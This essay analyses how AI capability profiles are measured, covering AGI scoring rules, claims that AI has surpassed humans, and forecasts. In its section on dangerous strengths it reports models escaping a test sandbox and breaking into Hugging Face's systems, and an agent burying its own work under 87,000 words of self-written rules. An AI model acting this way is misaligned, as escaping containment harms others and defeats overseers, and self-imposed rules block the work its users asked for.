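The best-known capability profile, from *A Definition of AGI*, scores an AI on ten abilities worth up to 10 points each and divides those points among narrower skills. An AI that matches a well-educated adult at everything gets 100%. The scoring doesn't use human averages or standard deviations.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
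| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored some of its zeros because it could not take in images or sound. It also scored zero for memory storage, as did GPT-5. In the sample tasks, a system must recall an address mentioned earlier in the day, summarise a film it saw the previous weekend, or keep following a user's corrections without reminders. Developers often work around this weakness by giving the model a very long input that contains everything it might need. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they become expensive and unreliable over days or weeks. Whether a file of notes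 should count as memory depends partly on whether we treat the harness as part of the system. People keep diaries too, but a person who could remember nothing without one would be seriously impaired.

Each ability counts equally, which is a simple way to reward breadth, but the way points are divided within each ability produces some odd results. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as "pointer fluency", for which the sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Avoiding false statements when recalling facts is worth four points, and both models scored zero on it.

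The knowledge questions also favor people with a particular education. European history and American history each have their own heading, while a single "world history" heading covers everywhere else, and its sample question is about the end of the Cold War. The sample question on current affairs is who the president of the United States is. Three more points are for English spelling, grammar and punctuation, so a professor in Jakarta who had never learned English would lose them. The test is unlikely to have measurement invariance between well-educated Americans and well-educated Indonesians. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that its examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and suggests that others adapt them.

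In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seem to be no published scores for later models. GPT-5's score of 57% is surely too low for the best AI of late 2026. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the skill of working out an unstated rule from feedback, but a year later GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect result on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require a great deal of that skill. Epoch AI's capability index does include newer models. It gives GPT-5 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, 162.5, but a single number can't show whether memory or mathematics improved.

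### Averages and weakest links

The total of 57% is an average, so ten points in mathematics can offset zero in memory. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and recommends reporting the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the average with stricter rules.

The rules all come from one formula, the generalised mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

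*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*).

The number *p* sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

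| Rule | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 50 | 10 |

Fourati applies these rules to the ten-ability profiles, using a total for GPT-5 that is one point higher than the current one. He also proposes an area measure, which averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of relying on a single value.

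| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% |
| Area measure | 7% | 24% |

Depending on which of three rules is used to combine its scores, GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI, about a quarter of the way, or at zero. Fourati regards the area measure as the most informative single figure because weak abilities lower it without reducing it to zero.

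However, the 24% depends heavily on the value that replaces scores of zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of 0.0001%, which isn't based on anything about GPT-5. Here is the geometric mean of the current profiles with other floors.

| Floor | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 24% |
| 1% | 9% | 39% |
| 5% | 18% | 45% |

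Raising the floor from 0.0001% to 1% lifts GPT-5's geometric mean from about 15% to about 39%, and its area measure from about 23% to about 36%. It also makes progress look slower, because GPT-5's geometric mean falls from 66 times GPT-4's to about four times.

A floor of 0.0001% is hard to defend as a measurement. If a system fails 30 memory tasks in a row, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. Ruling out anything above 0.0001% with 95% confidence would take about three million failures in a row. Someone who believes that GPT-5 had no long-term memory, and that such memory is essential, should say that it fails the definition and leave out the 24% score, which adds nothing to that verdict.

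Fourati also offers outside evidence for the area measure. Its 24% for GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions, and its 7% for GPT-4 is close to that model's 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and with dozens of benchmarks available it is easy to find one with a similar score.

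Fourati's second set of data, the published scores of several models on 17 benchmarks, better shows why the rule matters. None of these scores is zero, so the floor has no effect. The rules give the following results for three of the models.

| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 67% | 40% | 42% |
| Harmonic mean | 61% | 11% | 17% |

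Gemini 3 Pro leads under every rule. GPT-5.1 narrowly beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ordinary average but loses to it under the stricter rules, largely because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Which of the two is judged to have broader abilities could therefore depend entirely on the rule used to combine their scores.

Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely evaluators divide abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, the average of five narrower skills. Fourati shows that the weighted geometric mean of those skills is 19%, and the unweighted one is about 5%, because one skill scores zero. GPT-5's auditory processing score falls from 60% to about 1%. If evaluators divide abilities finely enough, any system or person will score zero on at least one.

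### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

Fourati argues that general intelligence requires an adequate level of every essential ability, and that a system without perception or long-term memory can't be called general. This gives some bad results when applied to people. Someone who is blind but would get full marks for the other nine abilities has an arithmetic mean of 90%, but with Fourati's floor, their geometric mean is 25% and their harmonic mean is practically zero. Many blind people do demanding jobs and live independently, partly by using hearing, touch and software in place of sight. Severe amnesia is much harder to work around. The formula gives both cases the same score, so someone has to decide separately which abilities are essential and what can substitute for them.

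The right rule for combining scores depends on what the scores are for. If an office has many separate questions to answer, each correct answer is useful by itself, so an average weighted by the number of questions of each kind measures total output. Being excellent at contracts then makes up for being poor at invoices, as long as some wrong invoices are acceptable.

Averaging scores can be badly misleading when one job needs several abilities in a row. Suppose a system finds the right documents 95% of the time, analyses them correctly 95% of the time and remembers the client's instructions 20% of the time. Its average score is 70%, but if the three are independent, it will finish the whole job only about 18% of the time. Improving the analysis to 100% would raise that to only 19%, while improving the memory to 95% would raise it to 86%.

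An employer can often give the step an AI system does worst to a person or to other software. The weakness then adds expense and delay but doesn't stop the work. Human specialists rely on others in the same way. A surgeon doesn't need to be able to do the hospital's accounts, because someone else does them. If we scored adults on every human occupation and kept only each person's lowest score, nearly everyone would get zero. Using the lowest score makes sense for basic abilities that a person needs all the time, but not much for professions.

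*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* makes a similar distinction. Someone who tends to forget future commitments can compensate by planning carefully, but excellent spatial reasoning won't let a person drive a car if they have never learned how. The paper's statistical model combines scores using a rule that can be adjusted between the average and the lowest score. The rule's setting came from a simulation with 20 invented agents, which showed that the method could recover profiles the researchers already knew. But the simulated agents followed the same rule that the method assumed, so the simulation doesn't show that real tasks follow it. The available evidence doesn't settle which rule fits which kinds of work.

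*A Definition of AGI* describes its equal weights as one reasonable choice among many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the definition's weights and aggregation rule remain open to choice where they could change the verdict, and asks people to disclose them. For a claim about breadth, it would also help to report the result under two or three rules, because if the system wins under all of them, the choice among them doesn't affect the conclusion.

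### Rating what tasks demand

Both the jaggedness index and the ten-ability score need some human standard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to do without a human population by rating what each question demands, using 18 scales they wrote. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five cover kinds of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a written description and three examples for every level.

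In a classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers. A separate measure records how easy the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all the scales. Five people rated a sample and agreed on final levels after discussing their disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. To find a model's level for one ability, Zhou and colleagues take the questions in which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability, and see how the model's success rate falls as that demand rises. The model's level is the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

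This largely removes one problem with ordinary scores, which is that they depend on the mix of easy and hard questions in the test. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would push its average below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change, so its estimated ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models or people took the test.

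The method can also check what benchmarks measure. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also relied considerably on most of the other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good system from a very good one.

The strongest evidence for the scales is that they predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program that used a question's ratings to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.50.

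| Questions to predict | Result using the scales |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

On familiar tasks, a language model trained for the same purpose did as well as the simple program, but it needed 300 hours on a specialised chip. Once the ratings existed, the simple program needed only four seconds on an ordinary processor. The language model reached 0.79 on new tasks and fell well behind the simple program on new benchmarks. A benchmark average gives the same prediction for every question, so it can't be used to predict which ones a system will get right. Still, a score of 0.75 leaves a lot of errors, and new benchmarks are the closest of the three tests to using an AI system for unfamiliar work.

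The tests used only text, and the most advanced model included was OpenAI's o1, so the particular profiles are out of date. There were also too few very hard questions to measure the best models' abilities precisely. Some of their estimated abilities were above 5, higher than the difficulty of most questions in the set.

A more basic limitation for comparing breadth is that the scales rely on human judgement about what makes a question hard, rather than on data from a human population. Level 4 in social understanding need not be as demanding as level 4 in mathematics, so a model that reaches 4 in both isn't necessarily even. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, which uses the same approach, states that its levels are not equivalent across abilities. Romero and colleagues propose tying each level to the share of people who could answer, which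 would fix this but would again require a good human sample. Without one, the scales are better for predicting where a system will fail than for deciding whether it is more uneven than a person.

### Why profiles are uneven

The most common explanation for uneven capability is that AI systems learn what their training rewards. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that progress is fast where there is plenty of data and a clear way to measure success, and slow elsewhere. Text records what people concluded but seldom how they noticed a mistake, changed their approach or guessed what someone else was feeling. Mineault and colleagues looked at the tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with three leading models, and found few that required such skills. In their example, leading models of late 2025 could write a working program for practising checkmates,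 but filled it with impossible positions and did not check them with the chess software they already had.

This fits the evidence that benchmarks for AI agents concentrate on programming, but that evidence is mostly correlational. Skills that are easy to measure may also be easier to learn, in which case more data would help less than Mineault and colleagues hope.

Zhou and colleagues have more direct evidence that different kinds of development improve different abilities, and so produce differently shaped profiles. In their 15 models, knowledge depended mainly on size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics, as expected. They were also better at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions covered the last of these.

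Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, studied a possible cause of uneven capability in networks small enough to examine completely. Each network saw records that added up to five totals, but only one total mattered for the prediction it had to make. After training, a simple program could read that total from the network's internal state with 97% to 98% accuracy, and the other four with only 5% to 10%. The networks had learned the part of the underlying skill that their task rewarded and little of the rest. Their average error was tiny, but they made large errors on some specially constructed cases. The same mechanism may explain failures in large language models, but nobody has shown that it does.

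### Whether profiles are evening out

Some of AI's most severe weaknesses have disappeared quickly, such as the near-total failure of leading models on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* compares six systems. The newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was similar to the others in language and knowledge but far better at planning actions. Its weakest areas still included keeping track of objects and reasoning about how to use them.

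Whether GPT-5's abilities are more uneven than GPT-4's depends on how one measures unevenness, even with the same data. The standard deviation of the ten ability scores, each out of 100, is 27 points for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's scores are more spread out in absolute terms. But GPT-5's average is about twice as high, and relative to the average, its spread is smaller by almost half. GPT-5 also scored zero on only one ability, compared with four for GPT-4.

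In Gans's economic model, the relative spread can stay the same as an AI system improves. The system has the answers at scattered points along a line of tasks and guesses in between, so it is least reliable in the middle of wide gaps. Suppose half the gaps are 2 units wide and half are 8. The average gap is 5 units wide, but a task at a random place on the line has an 80% chance of falling in a wide gap, so the gap around a user's task is 6.8 units wide on average. Doubling the number of points with known answers might shrink the gaps to 1 and 4 units. Errors would become smaller everywhere, but 80% of tasks would still fall in the wide gaps, which would still be four times as wide as the narrow ones.

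Gans can therefore explain how AI could keep improving and still surprise people with its failures. But this explanation depends on new knowledge arriving evenly along the line. Developers would make the profile smoother if they looked for the widest gaps and filled them first, which ARC-AGI-3 suggests they sometimes do.

Mineault and colleagues see a lack of progress in how AI's success rate declines as tasks get longer. They divide the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time by its time horizon, the length it completes half the time. This ratio was about 0.3 for early GPT models and has stayed at about 0.2 from GPT-4 onwards, although the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people it is about 0.04. They regard a lower ratio as better because success then falls more slowly on very long tasks, but it also means less reliability on short ones. If two agents both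 have a one-hour time horizon, the one with a ratio of 0.2 completes 12-minute tasks 80% of the time, while the one with a ratio of 0.04 reaches 80% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. The unchanged ratio shows that AI still fails in a different pattern from people, but not that it is less dependable at every task length.

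## What it would mean for AI to surpass humans

AI systems and people are both better at some tasks than others, so the claim that AI has surpassed humans can be true in one sense and false in another, given the same evidence. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

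### Seven claims

| What "surpassed humans" might mean | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| **Higher average:** the AI has a higher weighted average score than a given person | A lower average under the stated weights |
| **More wins:** it beats a given person on more tasks than it loses | At least as many losses as wins |
| **Greater breadth:** it can do more of the tasks than any one person can | One person who can do as many |
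| **Better than experts:** it beats the typical expert in every field | One field where the typical expert does better |
| **Dominance:** it is at least as good as every person at every task, and better than each person at something | One person who does better at one task |
| **Better than organised humanity:** it beats people working together, at everything they do | One project that an organisation does better |
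| **Faster learning:** it needs less practice than people do to reach the same level at new tasks | New tasks on which people need less practice |

A single silly mistake, such as miscounting coffee mugs, can refute the claim that AI is better than humans at every task, but it barely affects the claim that AI is better on average. People who argue over such mistakes often have different claims in mind.

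Dominance implies several of the weaker claims. If every task carries some weight, a system that dominates every person has a higher average than any of them. It also wins more tasks than it loses against each person, and it is broader than any one person unless somebody can do everything that anyone else can.

An AI that beats the typical expert in every field also has greater breadth than any one person, if typical experts are competent and nobody is competent in every field. But the best experts may still be better than the AI in their own fields. A person could also have a higher weighted average across fields than the AI. For example, a strong grandmaster could if chess carried 90% of the weight.

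An AI could be competent at more tasks than any person and still be worse than a person at most tasks and on average. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a pass mark of 50. An AI scores 50 on all of them, and the most versatile person scores 100 on six and 40 on four. The AI passes all ten tasks and the person passes only six, but the person has the higher average (76 to 50) and scores higher on six of the ten tasks.

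An AI can beat a person on most tasks and still have a lower average score. For example, an AI with scores of 60, 60 and 0 beats a person with scores of 50, 50 and 90 on two tasks out of three, but the AI's average is 40 and the person's is about 63. Majority comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B on most tasks, B beats C on most tasks, and C beats A on most tasks.

| | Translation | Cookery | Chess |
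|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Dana | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Eli | 10 | 50 | 90 |

The AI beats Dana on two of the three tasks, Dana beats Eli on two, and Eli beats the AI on two. So an AI may beat one person on most tasks but lose on most tasks to someone that person beats.

A group can give any task to its best member, so beating organised humanity at everything implies at least matching every individual at everything. The reverse doesn't hold, because no individual can build an airliner, and a system could outdo every individual without being able to build one either. If surpassing humans means only that AI would produce more in total than humanity does, we can't infer how well it would do any particular task.

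Faster learning doesn't imply any of the claims about present skill, because a fast learner might currently be a beginner at everything, or stop improving at a lower level than people do. One way to include learning in those claims is to add tasks such as "reach a conversational level in an unfamiliar language within a month".

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level idea, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*, 2026). In an interview, he added, "For me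 personally, I do think we're there."

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more bluntly that AGI has arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports the statement and notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Popularity is not evidence for any of the seven claims, since tools with narrow abilities can also be popular.

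*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reads Brockman's remark at the launch as a historical claim, like saying the first smartphone began the smartphone era. This reading seems fair, but it makes the remark very hard to refute, because almost any later progress would appear to confirm it.

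The AGI Society therefore compared Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed, from Turing's imitation game to robotics and driving. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. For the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, its evidence came from earlier GPT models rather than Astra. Astra itself scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of using a computer through its screen. Each score would have to be compared with a human score to show whether Astra has surpassed people.

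Of the seven claims, faster learning has the most direct support from Astra's results. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But these are small puzzle games, and the action count leaves out what Astra learned in training. On the other 4% of levels, at least half of the people who finished did as well as Astra or better, so even a nearly perfect score on this benchmark almost certainly falls short of dominance.

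The best evidence for greater breadth comes from a different model, GPT-5.4. On GDPval, the test based on 44 occupations, graders judged its work at least as good as an expert's in 83% of comparisons. No accountant could match experienced nurses and lawyers that often at their own paperwork. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 was broader than any one person at well-specified office tasks. But 83% is an average, so experts may still have usually won in some occupations. Astra would probably do at least as well on GDPval.

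It is easy to credit one AI system with another's results. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra's contribution was to put it into a form that a computer could check. The combined best results of several models should be compared with the combined best results of several people, not with those of one person.

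People can agree completely about what a system does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. *Levels of AGI* alone discusses nine prominent definitions. So the amount of disagreement over Astra doesn't show that AGI has not arrived, even though 虎嗅网 argues that nobody would disagree once it had.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested a typical claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on performance, but failed under those based on levels of ability, a profile of human mental abilities, or efficient learning. The result under economic definitions was undetermined because there was no evidence of AI replacing labour. The paper's sole author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. ARC-AGI-3 has since provided much better evidence about efficient learning,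 so at least that result needs to be reassessed.

### Ten tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a more definite test, in the form of a bet made in December 2024. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, will give $20,000 if it can't. Both agree that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

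| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

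A system that did everything in the first two rows would score only six points, so it would need at least two more from the last row to reach the eight required to pass. Hardly any person could score eight, so an AI that passed would have greater breadth than almost anyone, and an AI that failed would not necessarily be less general than a person. The test therefore measures whether AI surpasses individuals, although the label "AGI" makes it sound like a test of matching them. It also leaves out physical tasks, because Marcus and Brundage did not want the bet to depend on progress in robotics.

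The rules partly prevent developers from combining separate systems into a composite AI. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task by spending roughly $1 million on computing and putting in roughly ten person-weeks of work.

On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the judges have not ruled on any of them, and under the rules they should not count a task as failed merely because nobody has tried it. Marcus also found Astra's ARC result impressive but not proof of AGI, and thought the key question was how robust its abilities were.

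At least two of the tasks also look much closer than they did in 2024. Astra can learn new games, though the ARC games are far simpler than most commercial ones. It formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would succeed on all 20 only 36% of the time.

### Jagged AGI

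Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as an AI that can match most human experts at most kinds of intellectual work done on a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is almost AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

Mollick asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. Fable figured out how the keyboard's software controlled the lights and wrote six games that ran on the first try. When he told it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the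 business opened, so it shows that Fable can plan a business but not whether it can run one.

The weaknesses Mollick found were mostly in taste and judgement. He asked for an engaging version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable first produced an accurate but joyless website with tests, and then a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes but identified none of them itself. The final product, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months, is therefore partly evidence of what Fable can do when a professor reviews its work.

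*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), describes another of Mollick's experiments. A team of AI agents led by Fable built 328 virtual worlds in two days, of very mixed quality. Mollick told it to stop building new ones and polish those it had. Within days, its output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten, because it had created a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules to carry out the polishing. The same article reports that more than 1,000 agents under Fable built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days, so an AI that can organise that many agents can evidently still fail to judge when to stop.

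Mollick's definition sets a lower bar than beating experts in every field. A system could meet its literal terms by matching slightly more than half of experts on slightly more than half of computer tasks, even if it failed at the rest. His "almost" seems to reflect a stricter standard, under which serious gaps within a task also count against the system. His verdict is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because he chose the tasks, judged the results himself and had no human experts do the same work.

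The label is also a poor guide to progress. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick describing OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as "Jagged AGI" in April 2025, 19 months before Fable 5.2. The kind of weakness has changed since then. In 2025 Mollick complained of unreliability, but by late 2026 his complaint was no longer about simple errors.

### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) made the best-known academic case that AI has already reached human-level intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike way of thinking, because no individual person could meet those stricter conditions. We can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge their intelligence from what they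 do. Chen and colleagues argue that current language models qualify by the same standard. Their evidence includes a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations, and gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The main strength of Chen and his co-authors' argument is that it compares AI with individuals. Critics often point to something that AI can't do and some human can, but this refutes only dominance, the claim that AI can do everything any human can. They also answer the complaint that models need far more training data than children do. How much practice someone needed to acquire a skill doesn't determine whether they have it now.

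The most serious reply is about inferring general ability from behaviour. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, but that this is much less true of AI. She cites experiments in which several models did much worse on school arithmetic problems after Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average.

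Those models were from 2025 or earlier, and the newest would probably ignore the small kiwis. But Mitchell's point doesn't depend on this example, and it means that testers need to sample far more widely to establish a model's breadth than a person's. Mitchell also objects that claims about surpassing humans rest on benchmarks, which she thinks rarely predict what a system can do in practice. "Rarely" is too strong now that models routinely do long professional tasks, though their low scores on whole freelance projects in 2025 show why she worries.

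A related reply is that succeeding at a task some of the time is not dependable competence. According to 虎嗅网, Astra working alone succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 70 minutes. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so these figures don't count against Astra without a comparison to human success rates.

The argument from *Nature* also relies on results from several systems. GPT-4.5 impersonated people, and other models won the medals. It was fair to object that the evidence presented did not show one system doing all of these things, but that objection is becoming weaker as single models come to do them all.

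Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive whom Musser interviewed, sets an even lower standard and dates AGI to the first models that mastered language. In his view, predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. This standard requires generality but no particular level of skill, so AI could meet it while being worse than people at almost everything. Joscha Bach, who helped to found AGI research, answers that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from less reading. His standard is faster learning, so he and Agüera y Arcas could both be right. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. That is a good reason to deny that Astra has surpassed him, but not to deny that it has reached human level.

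### When the weakest ability catches up

Goertzel also calls the human level "an arbitrary point". One argument for this is that if AI's abilities develop unevenly, some will be far beyond human level by the time the weakest reaches it, so there will never be a time when AI is simply as capable as a human.

A hypothetical system has three abilities, measured in standard deviations from the human average, and each improves by one standard deviation a year.

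| | Memory | Planning | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| After one year | −2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| After three years | 0 | +3 | +6 | +3 |

The system is at human level now if judged by its average ability, but only in three years if judged by its weakest. At that point, its planning is better than that of about 999 people in 1,000. Both "human-level AI today" and "human-level AI in three years" would be correct descriptions of this system.

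The Gemini figures from the previous section give a small real example. If the two scores rose in step between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the mathematics score was already about 2.2 standard deviations above its human baseline when the visual puzzle score reached its own. *A Definition of AGI* would hide such a lead because it caps every ability at ten points. A system that scored 100% could match an ordinary educated adult in all ten abilities or be vastly better in nine of them.

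If AI's strong abilities stopped improving, its lead over humans would be smaller, but it would disappear only if those abilities got worse. AI already knows far more facts than any one person, for example, and would still know them when its memory for new events reached human level.

The argument is therefore sound as a point about the phrase "human-level AI", but people sometimes infer too much from it. It doesn't show that the weakest ability will catch up soon, or that the resulting system would outperform everyone at everything, since a system with median memory would still have a worse memory than half of people. The phrase is still useful for one ability at a time. For example, it makes sense to ask when AI will drive as safely as a person.

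### Dangerous strengths without breadth

Because AI abilities are uneven, a system can also become dangerous before it becomes broadly competent. Morris and colleagues describe generality as a floor under a model's abilities, and suggest that a rise in this floor may be an early sign of pronounced strengths, even while some weaknesses remain. A rule that applies only once those weaknesses are gone could therefore take effect years after the first serious danger.

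Computer security provides the clearest evidence that a model can have dangerous abilities without meeting any definition of AGI. OpenAI tested Astra without its usual safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet it failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use a computer through its screen. Axios reports that in July, OpenAI models in testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

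A model can get a perfect score on one hacking test and still fail at other hacking tasks. Astra succeeded on only 42.4% of ExploitGym, a related test. OpenAI also acknowledged that models might have seen some of the old security flaws before, so it built a new test from recent ones.

An AI's weaknesses can also limit the harm its strengths do. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, argues that AI can't automate a whole process if it fails at one critical step. This applies to crime as much as to legitimate work. A system that writes excellent exploits but can't choose a target or conceal its activity is less dangerous than people might expect from its exploit score.

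However, this protection can disappear quickly. As Mollick also notes, the whole process may suddenly work once developers fix the one failing step. A criminal doesn't have to wait for that, because a person can do the steps the AI can't. The danger then depends on the combined abilities of the AI and its user, so testing the AI's breadth alone may badly underestimate the danger.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of "AGI" can differ by decades partly because they refer to different achievements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a clear milestone, in which AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, expected it in 2047.

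Beating experts in every field is a demanding standard, in good part because it allows no exceptions. If AI met the standard in occupations at a steady pace from 2026 to 2050, it would meet it in half of them by 2038 and in 90% by late 2047. A single remaining occupation could delay the milestone for years after most office work had changed completely. If AI had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard in each of 100 occupations by some date, the chance that it would meet it in all of them by then would be only 37%.

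The 2050 estimate therefore does not mark when AI will start to compete with professionals. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof. The estimate assumes that the milestone comes this century, so it leaves out the possibility that it comes later or never.

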